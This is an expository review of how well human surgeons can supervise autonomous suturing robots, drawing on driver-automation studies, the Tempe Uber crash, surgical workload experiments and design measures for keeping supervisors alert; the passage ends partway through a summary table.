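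A larger trial with 29 Volvo drivers shows that not everyone becomes distracted gradually. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that two of the three groups were distracted more often in the second half of the month than in the first. Throughout the month, the third group, recruited from frequent highway drivers, was distracted more than 30% of the time when using the automation. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation than without it.

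The same institute also followed 14 newcomers to Tesla's Autopilot over about 12,000 miles. When the car detected no hands on the wheel, it showed a reminder, followed by louder warnings if the driver didn't respond. Between the first week and the fourth, reminders became 26% more frequent, but the rate at which they escalated fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time. In the seconds around each reminder, they looked away from the road and did other things more often than before. A surgeon who must approve every firing of a robot's needle could likewise learn to approve promptly without looking closely.

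Passive fatigue should ease overnight, so the changes over several weeks in the month-long trials fit complacency or habit better. The trials don't rule fatigue out, because comparing one week with another can't show whether drivers were also less attentive in the fortieth minute of a trip than in the fifth.

The cars also give drivers little reason to stay involved. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis in which one partially automated vehicle needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or roughly every two and a half to four hours at 60 mph. They left out studies in which drivers could choose to do something else, because they wanted to isolate the effect of having too little to do. On real roads, that effect is hard to separate from distraction, because a driver with nothing to do may pick up a phone before monotony tires them. Researchers would then record the result of boredom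 as distraction.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the driver's seat was an operator whose job was to supervise the car, which makes the case closer to surgery than the trials with volunteers are. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had detailed records of what the car and the operator did.

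According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator had completed a three-week training programme and supervised the car on the same route 73 times. Uber required her to watch both the road and the automation, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, to take over in an emergency, and to note any unusual events on a tablet. On the night of the crash, she had been on public roads for about 39 minutes, and the automation had been running without interruption for the last 19.

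| Seconds before impact | Automated car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a bend; the pedestrian is now where an attentive driver would normally look | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Looking down |
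| 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer |

The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. For almost all of that time, the car gave no warning of its failure. About 19 minutes earlier, the same operator had taken control within three seconds when the car did alert her that the automation was switching off.

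Her phone had been streaming a television show since before the car reached the public road. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came more than 20 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash.

Uber had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. In the 11 months to February 2018, they had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, so she wasn't the only one doing it. The company had no record of a problem with this operator and had rewarded her for her overall performance. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The NTSB argues that a second person can spot hazards and remind the first of their duties.

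The investigators called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of complacency. They found no evidence of fatigue in interviews, phone records or witness accounts. She had finished her previous shift at about three in the morning, but then had seven hours in which she could sleep. Such records are reasonable evidence against severe sleepiness, but not against passive fatigue.

The timing counts against passive fatigue as the first cause, because the show was playing before the operator had spent any time watching the road. But after months of uneventful shifts, she may have learned to expect boredom and brought something to relieve it. She may also have trusted the car too much after 73 trips, or simply wanted to watch the show and expected nobody to check. The video of her looking down fits all of these explanations. As with a missed stitch, investigators could tell them apart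 only by comparing many cases.

Before the crash, Uber required a break after four and a half hours of driving. Afterwards, it limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. The operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes, so neither rule would have given her a break before the crash. Uber addressed what went wrong that evening more directly by restoring the second operator and installing a system that chimes when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

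### Applying the road evidence to surgeons

Drivers who use a phone on a real motorway risk their own lives, but surgeons supervising a robot don't risk theirs. If that risk doesn't keep drivers watching, concern for the patient may not be enough to keep surgeons watching either. The Tempe crash shows that training and responsibility can also fail to keep an operator watching, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

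A surgeon is also less likely than a lone operator to watch television, because nurses and an anaesthetist would notice. In that respect, surgery is more like the Utah experiment, where drivers stayed alert with a researcher beside them. But colleagues can't see a surgeon's mind wander, and a camera that checks whether the surgeon is facing the screen wouldn't detect it either.

The main advantage of field studies over clock tests and hour-long simulator sessions is that they can last for months, long enough to show how people change as they get used to a machine. The Volvo drivers were attentive at first, so a hospital that tested surgeons only during their first few operations with a new robot would probably overestimate how closely they would watch it a year later.

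The month-long trials planted no faults and counted glances and hand movements rather than missed hazards. A driver who looks at a phone on an empty road usually misses nothing. Some drivers seem to adjust their attention to the conditions, since *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites studies in which they were less distracted when traffic or visibility got worse. The same review cites evidence that drivers who are motivated or told to watch the traffic have better situation awareness (perception and understanding of what is happening and what will come next) with automation than without it. A surgeon who no longer has to guide the needle might similarly notice bleeding elsewhere in the picture sooner.

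Counting the hazards that drivers overlooked without consequences requires someone to review the video. Surgical teams could do the same for a row of stitches. Independent surgeons could mark the bad stitches in a recording without knowing which ones the supervisor had corrected, then count how many the supervisor had missed early and late in the row.

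## Studies of surgeons working with autonomous assistance

Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the general web found no experiment that measured surgeons' attention, fatigue or takeovers while they supervised autonomous suturing or dissection. The searches weren't exhaustive, so a small study may exist. In the closest experiments on workload, participants, many of them students, kept operating while a robot handled a secondary task, such as suction or moving the camera.

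The lack of such an experiment matters because developers rely heavily on the supervisor. *STITCH* (2024), which presents a suturing robot, uses the term "augmented dexterity" for a robot that performs part of an operation under a surgeon who is "ready to take over at a moment's notice". *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) is more cautious. It describes letting the human decide when to step in as a large burden, because the supervisor has to watch continuously and predict what the robot will do next. The alternative is a robot that asks for help, but according to the paper, earlier work on such robots used mainly simulated tasks and simulated supervisors, and a simulated supervisor's responses presumably do not get worse over time.

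Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, reviewed 32 studies of autonomous surgical assistants. They excluded fully autonomous systems, which might have ruled out experiments on watching a robot sew. Engineers who build these robots often don't report how working with them affects people, and the review rejected 41 of the 96 papers read in full for not reporting such human factors.

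### Suction and camera control

A surgeon at a da Vinci console can steer only two instruments at a time. To clear blood with a third, the surgeon presses a pedal, moves the suction tool, and presses the pedal again to go back to sewing. Barragan, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery*, built a system that takes over suction when the user seems overloaded. The user wears a cap that records brain activity and glasses that track the eyes. Software uses both to classify mental workload as high or low, with about 80% accuracy in an earlier test. When the software detects a high workload, the robot moves the suction tool to the largest pool of blood.

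The paper reports 10 participants in its results but 8 students in its methods. Participants practised until they were proficient. The next day, they passed a needle through a training model that filled with mock blood, once with the autonomous suction and once controlling the suction tool themselves. Afterwards, they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance. Each overall score in the table is the sum of six ratings on 10-point scales, so the maximum is 60.

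| Average result | Manual suction | Autonomous suction |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 486 s | 334 s |
| Self-reported workload (out of 60) | 35.1 | 23.0 |
| Workload index from brain and eye recordings | 0.585 | 0.527 |
| Switches between tools | 11.2 | 0.8 |
| Time the first sewing instrument stood idle | 48% | 21% |
| Time the second sewing instrument stood idle | 55% | 37% |

Participants finished sooner with autonomous suction and found the task easier, but the difference in the workload index was not statistically significant. Barragan and colleagues suggest that the suction tool sometimes blocked the view and so created new mental demands. The experiment also had few participants, so it could have missed a modest improvement in workload.

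Yang, Barragan and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptive Human-Robotic Interaction Architecture for Augmenting Surgery Performance*, tested workload-triggered suction with nine new surgical trainees. The trainees performed better and reported less workload with it, and this time their gaze and brain activity also suggested less strain. The benefit doesn't seem to depend on the trigger. In *Controlling Cognitive Demands with Semi-Autonomous Suction Framework for Robotic-assisted Surgery*, autonomous suction without one also shortened the task and reduced reported workload.

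Moving the camera interrupts surgeons in a similar way, because on a da Vinci they let go of the instruments to do it. Pasini, Mariani and colleagues (2022), in *A virtual suturing task*, automated the camera in a virtual operation at a da Vinci console. The camera followed the instruments between stitches, then zoomed in and held still while the needle went through the tissue. Ten people aged 20 to 26 without medical training completed a seven-stitch task three times with the automated camera and three times with the usual pedal. They averaged 158.5 seconds with the automated camera and 207 seconds with the pedal. They also rated mental demand and overall workload significantly lower with the automated camera.

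About 70% of the studies in Colan and colleagues' review concerned camera guidance, and most of the reported effects on people were favourable. Less experienced surgeons sometimes benefited more. Few tests closely resembled real surgery, since 62% used artificial models and another 19% used simulations.

*Automated intracorporeal tool exchange with the Symphera multi-tool prototype* (2026) measured where surgeons looked with and without a device that changes instruments inside the body, so that the surgeon needn't pull one out and insert another. During operations on a pig model, two participants looked at the monitor 86.0% of the time with the device and 78.1% without it. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled both participants' observations, so it is weak evidence about surgeons in general. It is still consistent with the other findings that people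 with fewer side tasks can attend more closely to the main one.

### Less work while the hands stay busy

These experiments give reasonable evidence that autonomy can make an operation easier. They don't show that watching a robot is restful, because the participants were operating throughout. In the experiment by Barragan and colleagues, the sewing instruments moved for a larger share of the time with autonomous suction. The first instrument moved for about 52% of 486 seconds with manual suction and about 79% of 334 seconds with autonomous suction, which is roughly 250 to 265 seconds in both cases. The participants did about the same amount of needle work but no longer had to stop to deal with the blood.

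Automating a row of stitches would remove the needle work. A surgeon who has to sew, suction and manage bleeding at once has too much to do, and giving one of those jobs to a robot reduces the workload to a comfortable level. Handing over all of them may leave the surgeon with too little to do.

A surgeon could report low effort and low mental demand on the workload questionnaire because the work is going smoothly or because they have stopped paying attention. The questionnaire has no question about boredom, sleepiness or loss of interest that would help distinguish the two. The automatic detector could have the same problem. Barragan and colleagues trained it to separate an easy task from a hard one, so it might well classify a drowsy surgeon as comfortable.

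The tasks would also have been too short to show much passive fatigue even if participants had put down their instruments and watched. They took about five and a half minutes with autonomous suction and under three with the automated camera, far less time than rested drivers in the German simulator took to look tired.

A surgeon who is still operating may also notice a robot's mistakes more easily. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), a surgeon sewed an artificial wound by hand while a robot followed and held the thread. The robot succeeded on 23 of 25 stitches. On the other two, it reached so far off target that the surgeon had to let go of an instrument and correct it. These failures interrupted the sewing, so the surgeon could hardly overlook them. A robot that places the stitches itself can make a bad one without interrupting the surgeon.

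### Taking over at a surgeon's console

The closest study of takeover used a surgeon's console to drive a simulated car. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) attached a steering wheel to the hand controls of a da Vinci console, adapted its pedals, and connected the console to a driving simulator. The 15 volunteers were licensed drivers, not surgeons. The car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds while the volunteer typed a text message on a phone. Volunteers had to keep their heads outside the console's viewer, so they could not see the road.

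An alarm then sounded and the volunteer had to take control. In two of the four scenarios, a pedestrian had stepped in front of the car, while in the other two the pedestrian was safely on the pavement and the alarm was false. One scenario of each kind had oncoming traffic. Volunteers knew that they would lose points for braking unnecessarily, so they had to understand the scene before acting.

The volunteers took an average of 2.82 seconds to start using the controls when they went on to hit something and 2.7 seconds when they didn't, a difference that was not significant. Most of the collisions were with the kerb. The alarm sounded only three seconds before the car would reach the pedestrian, so the average volunteer first moved the controls with about 0.3 seconds left. Reacting a few tenths of a second faster would not have helped much, and a surgeon who can pause the robot will usually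 have more time.

After each scenario, the volunteers answered questions about what they had seen, and the researchers used the answers to score their awareness. Volunteers with higher scores had fewer collisions in the last two scenarios, but the relationship was not significant in the first two or across all four. Levendovics and colleagues suggest that drivers may need a minimum level of awareness to handle an emergency, and that understanding the scene matters more than merely seeing it.

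That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers tested four scenarios separately and found p-values of 0.019 and 0.033 in the last two. Neither is below 0.0125, the threshold set by a standard correction for four tests. A crash could also have affected what people remembered, because they answered the questions afterwards. Some questions had little to do with avoiding a collision. After the first scenario, 80% of volunteers knew that the pedestrian had caused the emergency, but only 40% remembered the colour of the pedestrian's trousers.

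The study tests how people take over after disengaging from a task, not after becoming fatigued by it. The volunteers texted for less than a minute, which is too short and too active to cause passive fatigue, and they weren't monitoring anything. The closest surgical equivalent would be a surgeon who leans back from the console to answer a message while the robot sews. No group watched the road throughout, so the study can't show how much harm looking away did. Levendovics and colleagues recommend adding such a group. Their set-up would test fatigue if one group stayed at the viewer for 40 minutes before the alarm.

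### Giving the robot more or less of the task

Zhou, Cabrera and Wachs (2017), in *Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks*, compared different amounts of human involvement in two short surgical exercises. Ten engineering students controlled a two-armed robot, each using two of five interfaces. At the lowest level of autonomy, they moved the robot in small increments with a keyboard. At a higher level, they spoke a command for each action and the robot worked out the movements. The researchers also had the robot do the exercises alone.

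In the harder exercise, moving three rings across a pegboard, the robot was fastest alone, at 60.6 seconds, but dropped an average of 0.70 rings per attempt. With spoken commands, the exercise took 77.1 seconds and the robot dropped 0.20 rings. With the keyboard, the figures were 272 seconds and 0.15 rings. In the easier exercise, a straight cut, the computer-controlled robot was the most accurate. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a simple task needs little supervision and that a more complex one benefits from involving the human.

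When the robot worked alone, the operator was completely disengaged, so the dropped rings reflect the robot's skill rather than lapses in supervision. This result therefore doesn't show that people supervise better when they have more to do. More involvement didn't always help either, as students who steered the robot with a hand-tracking sensor dropped 1.30 rings per attempt, the most of any condition. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure attention or fatigue, and most attempts took only a minute or two.

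The spoken commands took about 16 seconds per attempt and gave the student something to do at every step. In a row of stitches, a surgeon who had to choose each stitch aloud would probably stay more involved than one who only watched, unless giving the commands became automatic.

### The surgeon at the console and the team at the bedside

Ordinary robotic surgery also gives some idea of what supervising from a console would be like. According to a review by Wong and Crowe (2023), *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, surgeons at a console tend to become immersed in the three-dimensional picture, which makes them less aware of the patient, the team and the robot's arms, which can collide. Immersion also protects them from distraction. It may be more common among surgeons who are still learning.

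Immersion might help a supervising surgeon, because the tissue fills the view and there are fewer visual distractions. But a surgeon who has blocked out the room is also more like the drivers in simulators, who had no colleagues to keep them alert.

The team can make up for some of what the surgeon misses. Krog, Spanager and colleagues (2025), in *Team members' reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery*, recorded six teams, with 13 doctors and 20 nurses in total, debriefing after a simulated kidney operation with massive bleeding. An assistant surgeon with console experience described the person at the console as "somewhat detached from what is happening in the room". The assistant surgeon stands beside the patient and can see the anaesthesia staff's faces, so teams relied on the assistant to pass information between those staff and the console.

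This support was unreliable. Team members worried about disturbing the console surgeon and sometimes said too little. An observer recalled complete silence when one surgeon asked whether everyone agreed that they would soon have to convert to open surgery. Both anaesthesiologists were reluctant to believe that the bleeding had stopped, because blood can collect outside the camera's view. A surgeon supervising a robot through the same camera would not see that blood either, however alert they were.

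An assistant surgeon whose team rarely sees bleeding said they had been "a little bit behind" in realising what was happening during an exercise. The surgeon was operating by hand, so an autonomous phase could not have caused the delay. A study of autonomous phases would need a comparison with manual surgery to separate delays caused by autonomy from the ordinary difficulty of recognising a rare emergency.

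The bedside team may resemble a robot's supervisor more than the surgeon at the console does. Because the surgeon controls the camera and three instruments, assistants and nurses have less to do than in other keyhole surgery, but they still have to act quickly when something goes wrong. Wong and Crowe report that this lighter workload can lead to wandering attention and side conversations. Some teams counteract this by learning more about the technology or by teaching during the operation. These observations fit the theory of underload but don't prove it, because a bedside assistant may also be inexperienced or have a robot arm blocking the view.

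Real operations also have many more interruptions than laboratory vigilance tests. Wong and Crowe cite research in which disruptions took up 20% of operating time. Some interruptions might refresh a supervising surgeon, as short breaks did in the clock tests, but others would distract the surgeon just as the needle enters the tissue.

### A direct test

A direct test would have surgeons supervise a robot for long enough to tire, then introduce a problem and measure how well they handle it. Most of the equipment already exists. Pasini and colleagues have a virtual suturing task that runs at a da Vinci console, and a programmer could script a robot to sew in it. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) used software to inject faults into a surgical robot to check whether a safety monitor would catch them. The same approach could test a human supervisor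 without endangering a patient.

The participants should be surgeons who already sew with a robot. They would all first do an hour of demanding manual dissection, because the practical question is whether an autonomous phase helps a tired surgeon recover. Researchers would then randomly assign them to three groups.

| Group | After the hour of dissection | What a comparison with the watching group would show |
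|---|---|---|
| Watching | Supervises the robot as it sews | |
| Sewing | Sews the same row by hand | Whether watching leaves a surgeon less ready than operating |
| Resting | Leaves the console and returns two minutes before the problem | Whether watching restores a surgeon as well as a real break does |

This phase would last 10 minutes for half of each group and 60 minutes for the other half. STAR took about an hour to join two ends of bowel, while 10 minutes is too short for much of the decline to occur. If watching causes fatigue, the watching group should perform worse after 60 minutes than after 10, and its performance should fall by more than the sewing group's.

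Every surgeon would first see the robot complete the same number of faultless rows, so that all three groups trust it equally. The resting group, like a rested colleague, would then help to separate fatigue from complacency. Its members would need the two minutes to find out which stitch the robot had reached. Otherwise, they might do badly only because they had missed the start.

Each surgeon would come on two days, with the order of the problems randomised. On one day, the phase would end with a silent failure, in which the needle catches only one layer of bowel and the robot carries on. On the other, a vessel beside the seam would start to bleed without triggering an alarm. The sewing group would face only the bleeding, since it has no robot to check. Each session would include only one problem, because repeated failures would remind surgeons to keep watching. Surgeons would probably be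 more suspicious on the second day, so the researchers should also analyse the first day separately.

For the bad stitch, the main outcome would be whether the surgeon stops the robot before it finishes the next stitch. For the bleeding, it would be the time from the first visible blood until the surgeon controls the right vessel. Researchers should also record how soon the surgeon takes the controls, how much blood the virtual patient loses, whether the surgeon clips the wrong structure, and how often the surgeon stops the robot without cause.

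Questionnaires on engagement, sleepiness and workload would show whether surgeons can tell that they have become less ready. Manzey and Luz (2011), in *Automation in Surgery*, provide a model for combining such measures. They had surgical novices perform a simulated operation on the bone behind the ear with and without an automated guidance system, and assessed performance, workload and situation awareness together. Pausing the simulation to ask surgeons what is happening would measure their awareness well, but it would also make them more alert, so researchers should do this only with extra surgeons who don't go on to face the problem.

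The main obstacle is the number of surgeons required. Suppose 90% of watching surgeons catch the bad stitch after 10 minutes and 70% catch it after 60. Researchers would need about 62 surgeons at each duration, or 124 in the watching group alone, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. The experiments described above had between 2 and 15 participants, and a study that small could easily miss a decline that matters to patients.

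Several hospitals could share the work if they used the same simulator. Researchers could also get more data from each surgeon by asking them to rate every stitch, but this regular task might prevent the fatigue the researchers want to study.

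## Experiments on keeping a supervisor ready

A hospital that bought a suturing robot today would have to choose its safeguards before anyone had run that experiment. Researchers have tried several ways to keep a supervisor ready, mostly with drivers in simulators and with early prototypes of surgical systems. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation*, sort such measures into six groups. A designer can:

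- avoid giving anyone the job of watching
- reduce the amount of watching
- change how the job feels, for instance by letting the person and the machine share control
- train, select or reward the people who do it
- help them understand what the automation is doing
- use the surroundings, for instance by relating the automation's limits to the situation ahead.

Three raters applied these groups to 34 earlier publications. About 70% or more favoured helping people understand the automation or using the surroundings. Fewer than 5% favoured removing the job, partly because the search terms were about keeping attention in supervisory control. These shares show what researchers recommend, which may differ from what works. The groups are also loose, since all three raters chose the same main group for only six publications.

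Surgeons could avoid the job of monitoring by sewing while the robot handles suction. But if the robot sews and can fail without raising an alarm, someone has to watch it, and the measures below are for that person.

### Returning control at intervals

One way to reduce the watching is to hand the work back to the surgeon now and then. Doing the task should bring its goal back to mind, and it keeps the surgeon in practice. Cabrall and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy temporarily returned an automated task to its operators, who afterwards monitored the automation better than people who had never taken the task back. In 1995, Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched people between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. They performed better with the shorter cycles but had to work harder, and the researchers concluded that very short cycles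 are disruptive when someone has several tasks to do.

Wu, Kihara and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of scheduled manual driving on drowsiness and response to take over*, tested how long the benefit lasts. Their 115 participants, aged 20 to 70, spent 31 minutes in a simulated automated car, then received a request to take over before a collision. One group drove by hand for ten minutes, then had another ten minutes of automation before the request. By then, the manual driving no longer made a significant difference to drowsiness, measured by self-ratings and blink length. It didn't significantly change how younger drivers responded, but it made older drivers slower to steer and brake. Wu and colleagues advise against unnecessary switching for older drivers.

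If a surgeon placed every tenth stitch by hand at STAR's pace on artificial bowel, those would be stitches 10 and 20 of about 24, roughly 23 and 46 minutes into the row. If the benefit faded as quickly as it did in the car, the surgeon would be without it for most of the row. Placing every fourth stitch would keep the gaps under ten minutes, but the surgeon would sew a quarter of the row. A stitch in living bowel demands more than driving a simulated car, so the benefit of placing one might last longer.

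Each manual stitch also requires two changes of control. The surgeon has to take up the instruments and find the right spot, and the robot has to image the tissue again before it continues. The surgeon's stitches would probably be less evenly spaced than the robot's. The surgeon would get some practice, but two easy stitches per operation would do little for the skill needed to stitch a swollen corner. It might be better to give the surgeon the corner stitches, where about half of STAR's faults occurred, so that the surgeon practises the difficult cases and the robot has fewer chances to fail.

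### Voice prompts

A spoken prompt can keep a supervisor awake and direct their attention to something important. In *Exploring the benefits of conversing with a digital voice assistant*, Mahajan, Large and colleagues had 24 people make two simulated drives, each with about 25 minutes of automation. On one drive, a voice assistant started an exchange at least every three minutes, and each exchange usually lasted 30 to 60 seconds. The assistant talked about traffic, speed limits and rest stops, and offered to play music. Its speech was a set of recordings that the experimenter played at suitable moments.

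Six drivers briefly nodded off on the drive without the assistant, and none did with it. Drivers rated their sleepiness just before the takeover request at 5.5 out of 9 with the assistant and 6.8 without it, although they gave these ratings from memory after the drive. With the assistant, they also looked more often at the road ahead and at roadside objects.

The paper's abstract reports a 39% increase in the likelihood of a timely takeover, but the statistical model behind that figure estimates how long a takeover takes. In that model, drivers needed 39% less time to have their hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals and eyes on the road. The published standard error implies a plausible range of about 10% to 59%, which may be too narrow because the model used ten explanatory variables for only 24 people.

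The assistant had also told drivers about a pedestrian crossing and a new speed limit shortly before they had to take over. They may have been faster because they knew what was coming, because they were more awake, or both. A third drive with conversation about unrelated topics would have helped separate these explanations. In the experiment with 180 students, spoken trivia made drivers less tired but didn't make them brake sooner, so what the assistant says may matter. But the comparison is rough because those students faced a sudden hazard, while Mahajan and colleagues used roadworks beside the lane and a red light.

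A suturing robot could announce that the next stitch is at a corner, or that the tissue there has moved since the surgeon approved the plan. The surgeon would then watch closely when a fault is most likely. But the robot can only announce risks that its software detects. A surgeon who learns to look up at each announcement may stop checking the stitches in between, and an unannounced fault in one of those would be easier to miss than if the robot gave no warnings at all.

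### Approval points

A robot can also stop and wait until the surgeon agrees to the next step. The closest example in the review by Cabrall and colleagues is a motorway simulation by Lutteken, Zimmermann and Bengler, in which the car controlled its speed and steering while the driver decided on lane changes as a "manager of consent". Points and a virtual currency made drivers more cooperative in traffic. This shows that rewards can change how people use consent, but it is little evidence that giving consent keeps them alert.

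A surgeon who approves a whole suture plan makes one careful decision while nothing is moving, then has nothing to decide until the tissue shifts or a stitch goes wrong. Confirming each stitch spreads about 24 smaller decisions over the hour and gives the surgeon a reason to look just before the needle fires. The operator in STAR's pig trials did both, yet a third of the stitches still needed correction. A log that separated stitches the operator refused to approve from bad stitches the operator had approved would show how much the confirmations helped.

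Confirmation is likely to become routine when the answer is almost always yes and the surgeon can give it without looking. If a robot misplaces one stitch in a hundred, a surgeon who confirms every stitch without checking will be right 99% of the time. The Tesla drivers who learned to nudge the wheel in time found a similar shortcut. Frequent decisions don't guarantee attention either, since the students who supervised drones made a decision every two minutes and still became less accurate.

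A better question would require the surgeon to look before answering. For example, the surgeon could touch the point on the screen where the needle should enter, and the robot could place the stitch only if that point matched its own plan. A mismatch would show that one of them had misjudged the tissue. Because this would take longer than pressing a button, it would suit stitches at corners or in swollen tissue better than every stitch in a straight row.

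### Making the robot depend on the surgeon's gaze

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2024) built a robot that helps only while its user looks at the work (*Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human–Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement*). The robot drills pilot holes for the screws that stabilise the spine. The user wears a headset that displays a model of the vertebra and tracks their eyes, and holds a device whose movements guide the drill.

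The software calculates *a*, the share of the last two seconds in which the user's gaze rested on the drill, the bone or the planned path. After some smoothing, it converts *a* into *w*, the robot's share of control:

w = (a − 0.1) / 0.8, for a between 0.1 and 0.9

*w* is 0 below that range and 1 above it. If a user has looked at the drill for one of the last two seconds, *a* is 0.5, so the robot's share is also 0.5. The robot drills at a millimetre per second when *w* is 1. When *w* is 0, the robot still keeps the drill in line, but the drill advances only if the user pushes.

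Three participants drilled holes 3 cm deep in synthetic bone, once under full robot control, once under full human control and once with the gaze-based system. While drilling each hole, they spent 20 seconds solving arithmetic problems on another screen. Chen and colleagues counted drill movement during this distraction as unsafe. They report that the gaze-based system allowed the least unsafe movement and required the least force from participants overall.

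Three people are too few to establish a general advantage. The safety result also mostly confirms that the software works as designed, since a drill that loses power when the user looks away should move less while the user looks elsewhere to do sums. The drilling takes about half a minute at a millimetre per second, so the experiment didn't test fatigue. The system would also rate a tired surgeon as fully attentive if they stared at the drill while thinking about something else.

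Returning control to someone because they have stopped paying attention also risks handing it over when they aren't ready to take it. Cabrall and colleagues cite a 2014 simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues, in which the car returned control either at fixed intervals or when the driver had looked away from the road for some time. Drivers controlled the car better when the handovers were predictable. The drilling robot limits this danger because the drill stops advancing if nobody pushes. A suturing robot would need a different rule, such as finishing the current stitch and then pausing, because letting go with the needle halfway through the bowel could tear the tissue.

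Don Norman proposed making automation seem less capable than it is, so that people take more care. Cabrall and colleagues acknowledge that this might be unethical deception. It would also suit surgery poorly, because surgeons need to know accurately what the robot can do to judge when to step in.

### Monitoring the supervisor

A hospital could also monitor the surgeon and sound an alarm, instead of tying the robot's movements to the surgeon's attention. *A System for Surgeon Fatigue Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (Paul and Pandya, 2025) describes a monitor for the da Vinci console that tracks how often the surgeon blinks, whether the instruments collide and how well the surgeon uses the available workspace, and alerts the surgeon to signs of fatigue. In tests with simulated signs, including reduced blinking, abrupt tool movements and poor use of the workspace, the system detected them and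 gave timely alerts. Paul and Pandya state that it still needs studies with people and clinical trials, so nobody yet knows how well its alerts match real fatigue.

During an autonomous phase, the robot moves the instruments, so the instrument measures would no longer reflect the surgeon's state. Only the blink rate would, and it is hard to interpret. Paul and Pandya simulated fatigue with reduced blinking, whereas Mahajan and colleagues treat more frequent blinking as a sign of drowsiness. In the drives Mahajan and colleagues studied, neither blink frequency nor blink length differed significantly with and without the voice assistant, even though six drivers had nodded off without it.

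False alarms would be a problem even with a fairly accurate monitor, because a surgeon is attentive most of the time. Suppose a surgeon is inattentive in 5% of five-minute periods, and a monitor catches 80% of those periods but also goes off in 10% of the attentive ones. In 1,000 periods, it would give 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, or slightly more than one false alarm per hour. Surgeons would soon learn to dismiss the alarms, and one could distract them as the needle enters the tissue.

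Car makers reduce this problem by starting with a mild warning. Cabrall and colleagues describe how a Tesla from about 2017 responded when it detected no hands on the wheel. It displayed a message, flashed the edge of the display two seconds later and beeped after 15 seconds. After 30 seconds, it turned off automatic steering for the rest of the drive and began to slow down. A surgical robot could likewise show a message, then sound a tone, then pause at the end of the stitch. Withdrawing the robot for the rest of the operation would make less sense, since an inattentive surgeon would then have to sew the remaining stitches by hand.

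Like the gaze-based drill, an eye monitor can't show whether a surgeon understands what they are looking at. Measuring stress wouldn't solve this, because a surgeon whose mind has wandered during a quiet row might look calm. According to Healthcare in Europe, researchers found that physiological signals during robotic surgery matched the stress surgeons reported, and they suggest using the signals to find demanding moments when reviewing an operation afterwards.

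Asking the surgeon questions would test understanding more directly. Between stitches, for example, the robot could ask whether the last stitch caught both layers of bowel. Such questions would also make the surgeon more alert.

### Relief and structured pauses

An alarm is of limited use if nobody can replace the surgeon. Patient Safety Solutions' *FDA Approval of Concussion Tool* (2021) discusses the idea of hospital staff taking short attention tests on their phones during long shifts, and notes that someone must be available to relieve anyone who fails.

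In *The second “time-out”* (2013), Song, Vemana and colleagues propose a planned pause three to four hours into a long robotic operation. The team turns on the lights, checks the patient's position under the drapes, reviews blood loss and counts the equipment again. The surgeon considers why the operation is taking so long and whether to ask another surgeon for advice. The team also assesses its mental and physical engagement and decides whether anyone needs a short break or whether a new assistant should take over.

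Surgeons at the hospital in St. Louis had used the checklist voluntarily for about a year. Some liked it, and it could take only a few minutes, but studies of its effectiveness were still under way. It also relies on people's judgement of their own fatigue, and in the driving experiments such judgements predicted response times poorly.

A pause after three hours comes too late for fatigue that might develop in an hour of robotic suturing, because the robot could start and finish a whole row of stitches before then. A hospital could adapt the idea by checking on the surgeon just before an autonomous phase and again partway through, while the robot holds still between stitches. The clock tests suggest that even a brief interruption could help the surgeon notice faults.

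Having a second surgeon take over gives the first a break and brings in someone who hasn't spent the last half hour watching. But the incoming surgeon has to catch up on the operation, including which stitches looked doubtful, where the tissue has swollen and whether the robot has changed its plan. Mahajan and colleagues report that drivers in an experiment by Merat and colleagues needed 35 to 40 seconds to regain control of the steering after the automation stopped, even though they had been in the car the whole time. A surgeon coming from another room would probably need longer.

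The robot should therefore pause for the handover, and both surgeons should watch the next stitch or two together. They would have to agree on when responsibility passes from one to the other, or each might assume that the other was watching. Staffing is the larger obstacle, because a robot that occupies two surgeons may save the hospital very little.

### Activity or rest

Most of these measures give the surgeon more to do, and only relief and pauses offer much rest.

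| Measure | Activity | Rest | Who has tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual stitches | A few minutes at a time | No, but a change from watching | Drivers, with scheduled manual driving |
| Voice prompts | A little | No | Drivers |
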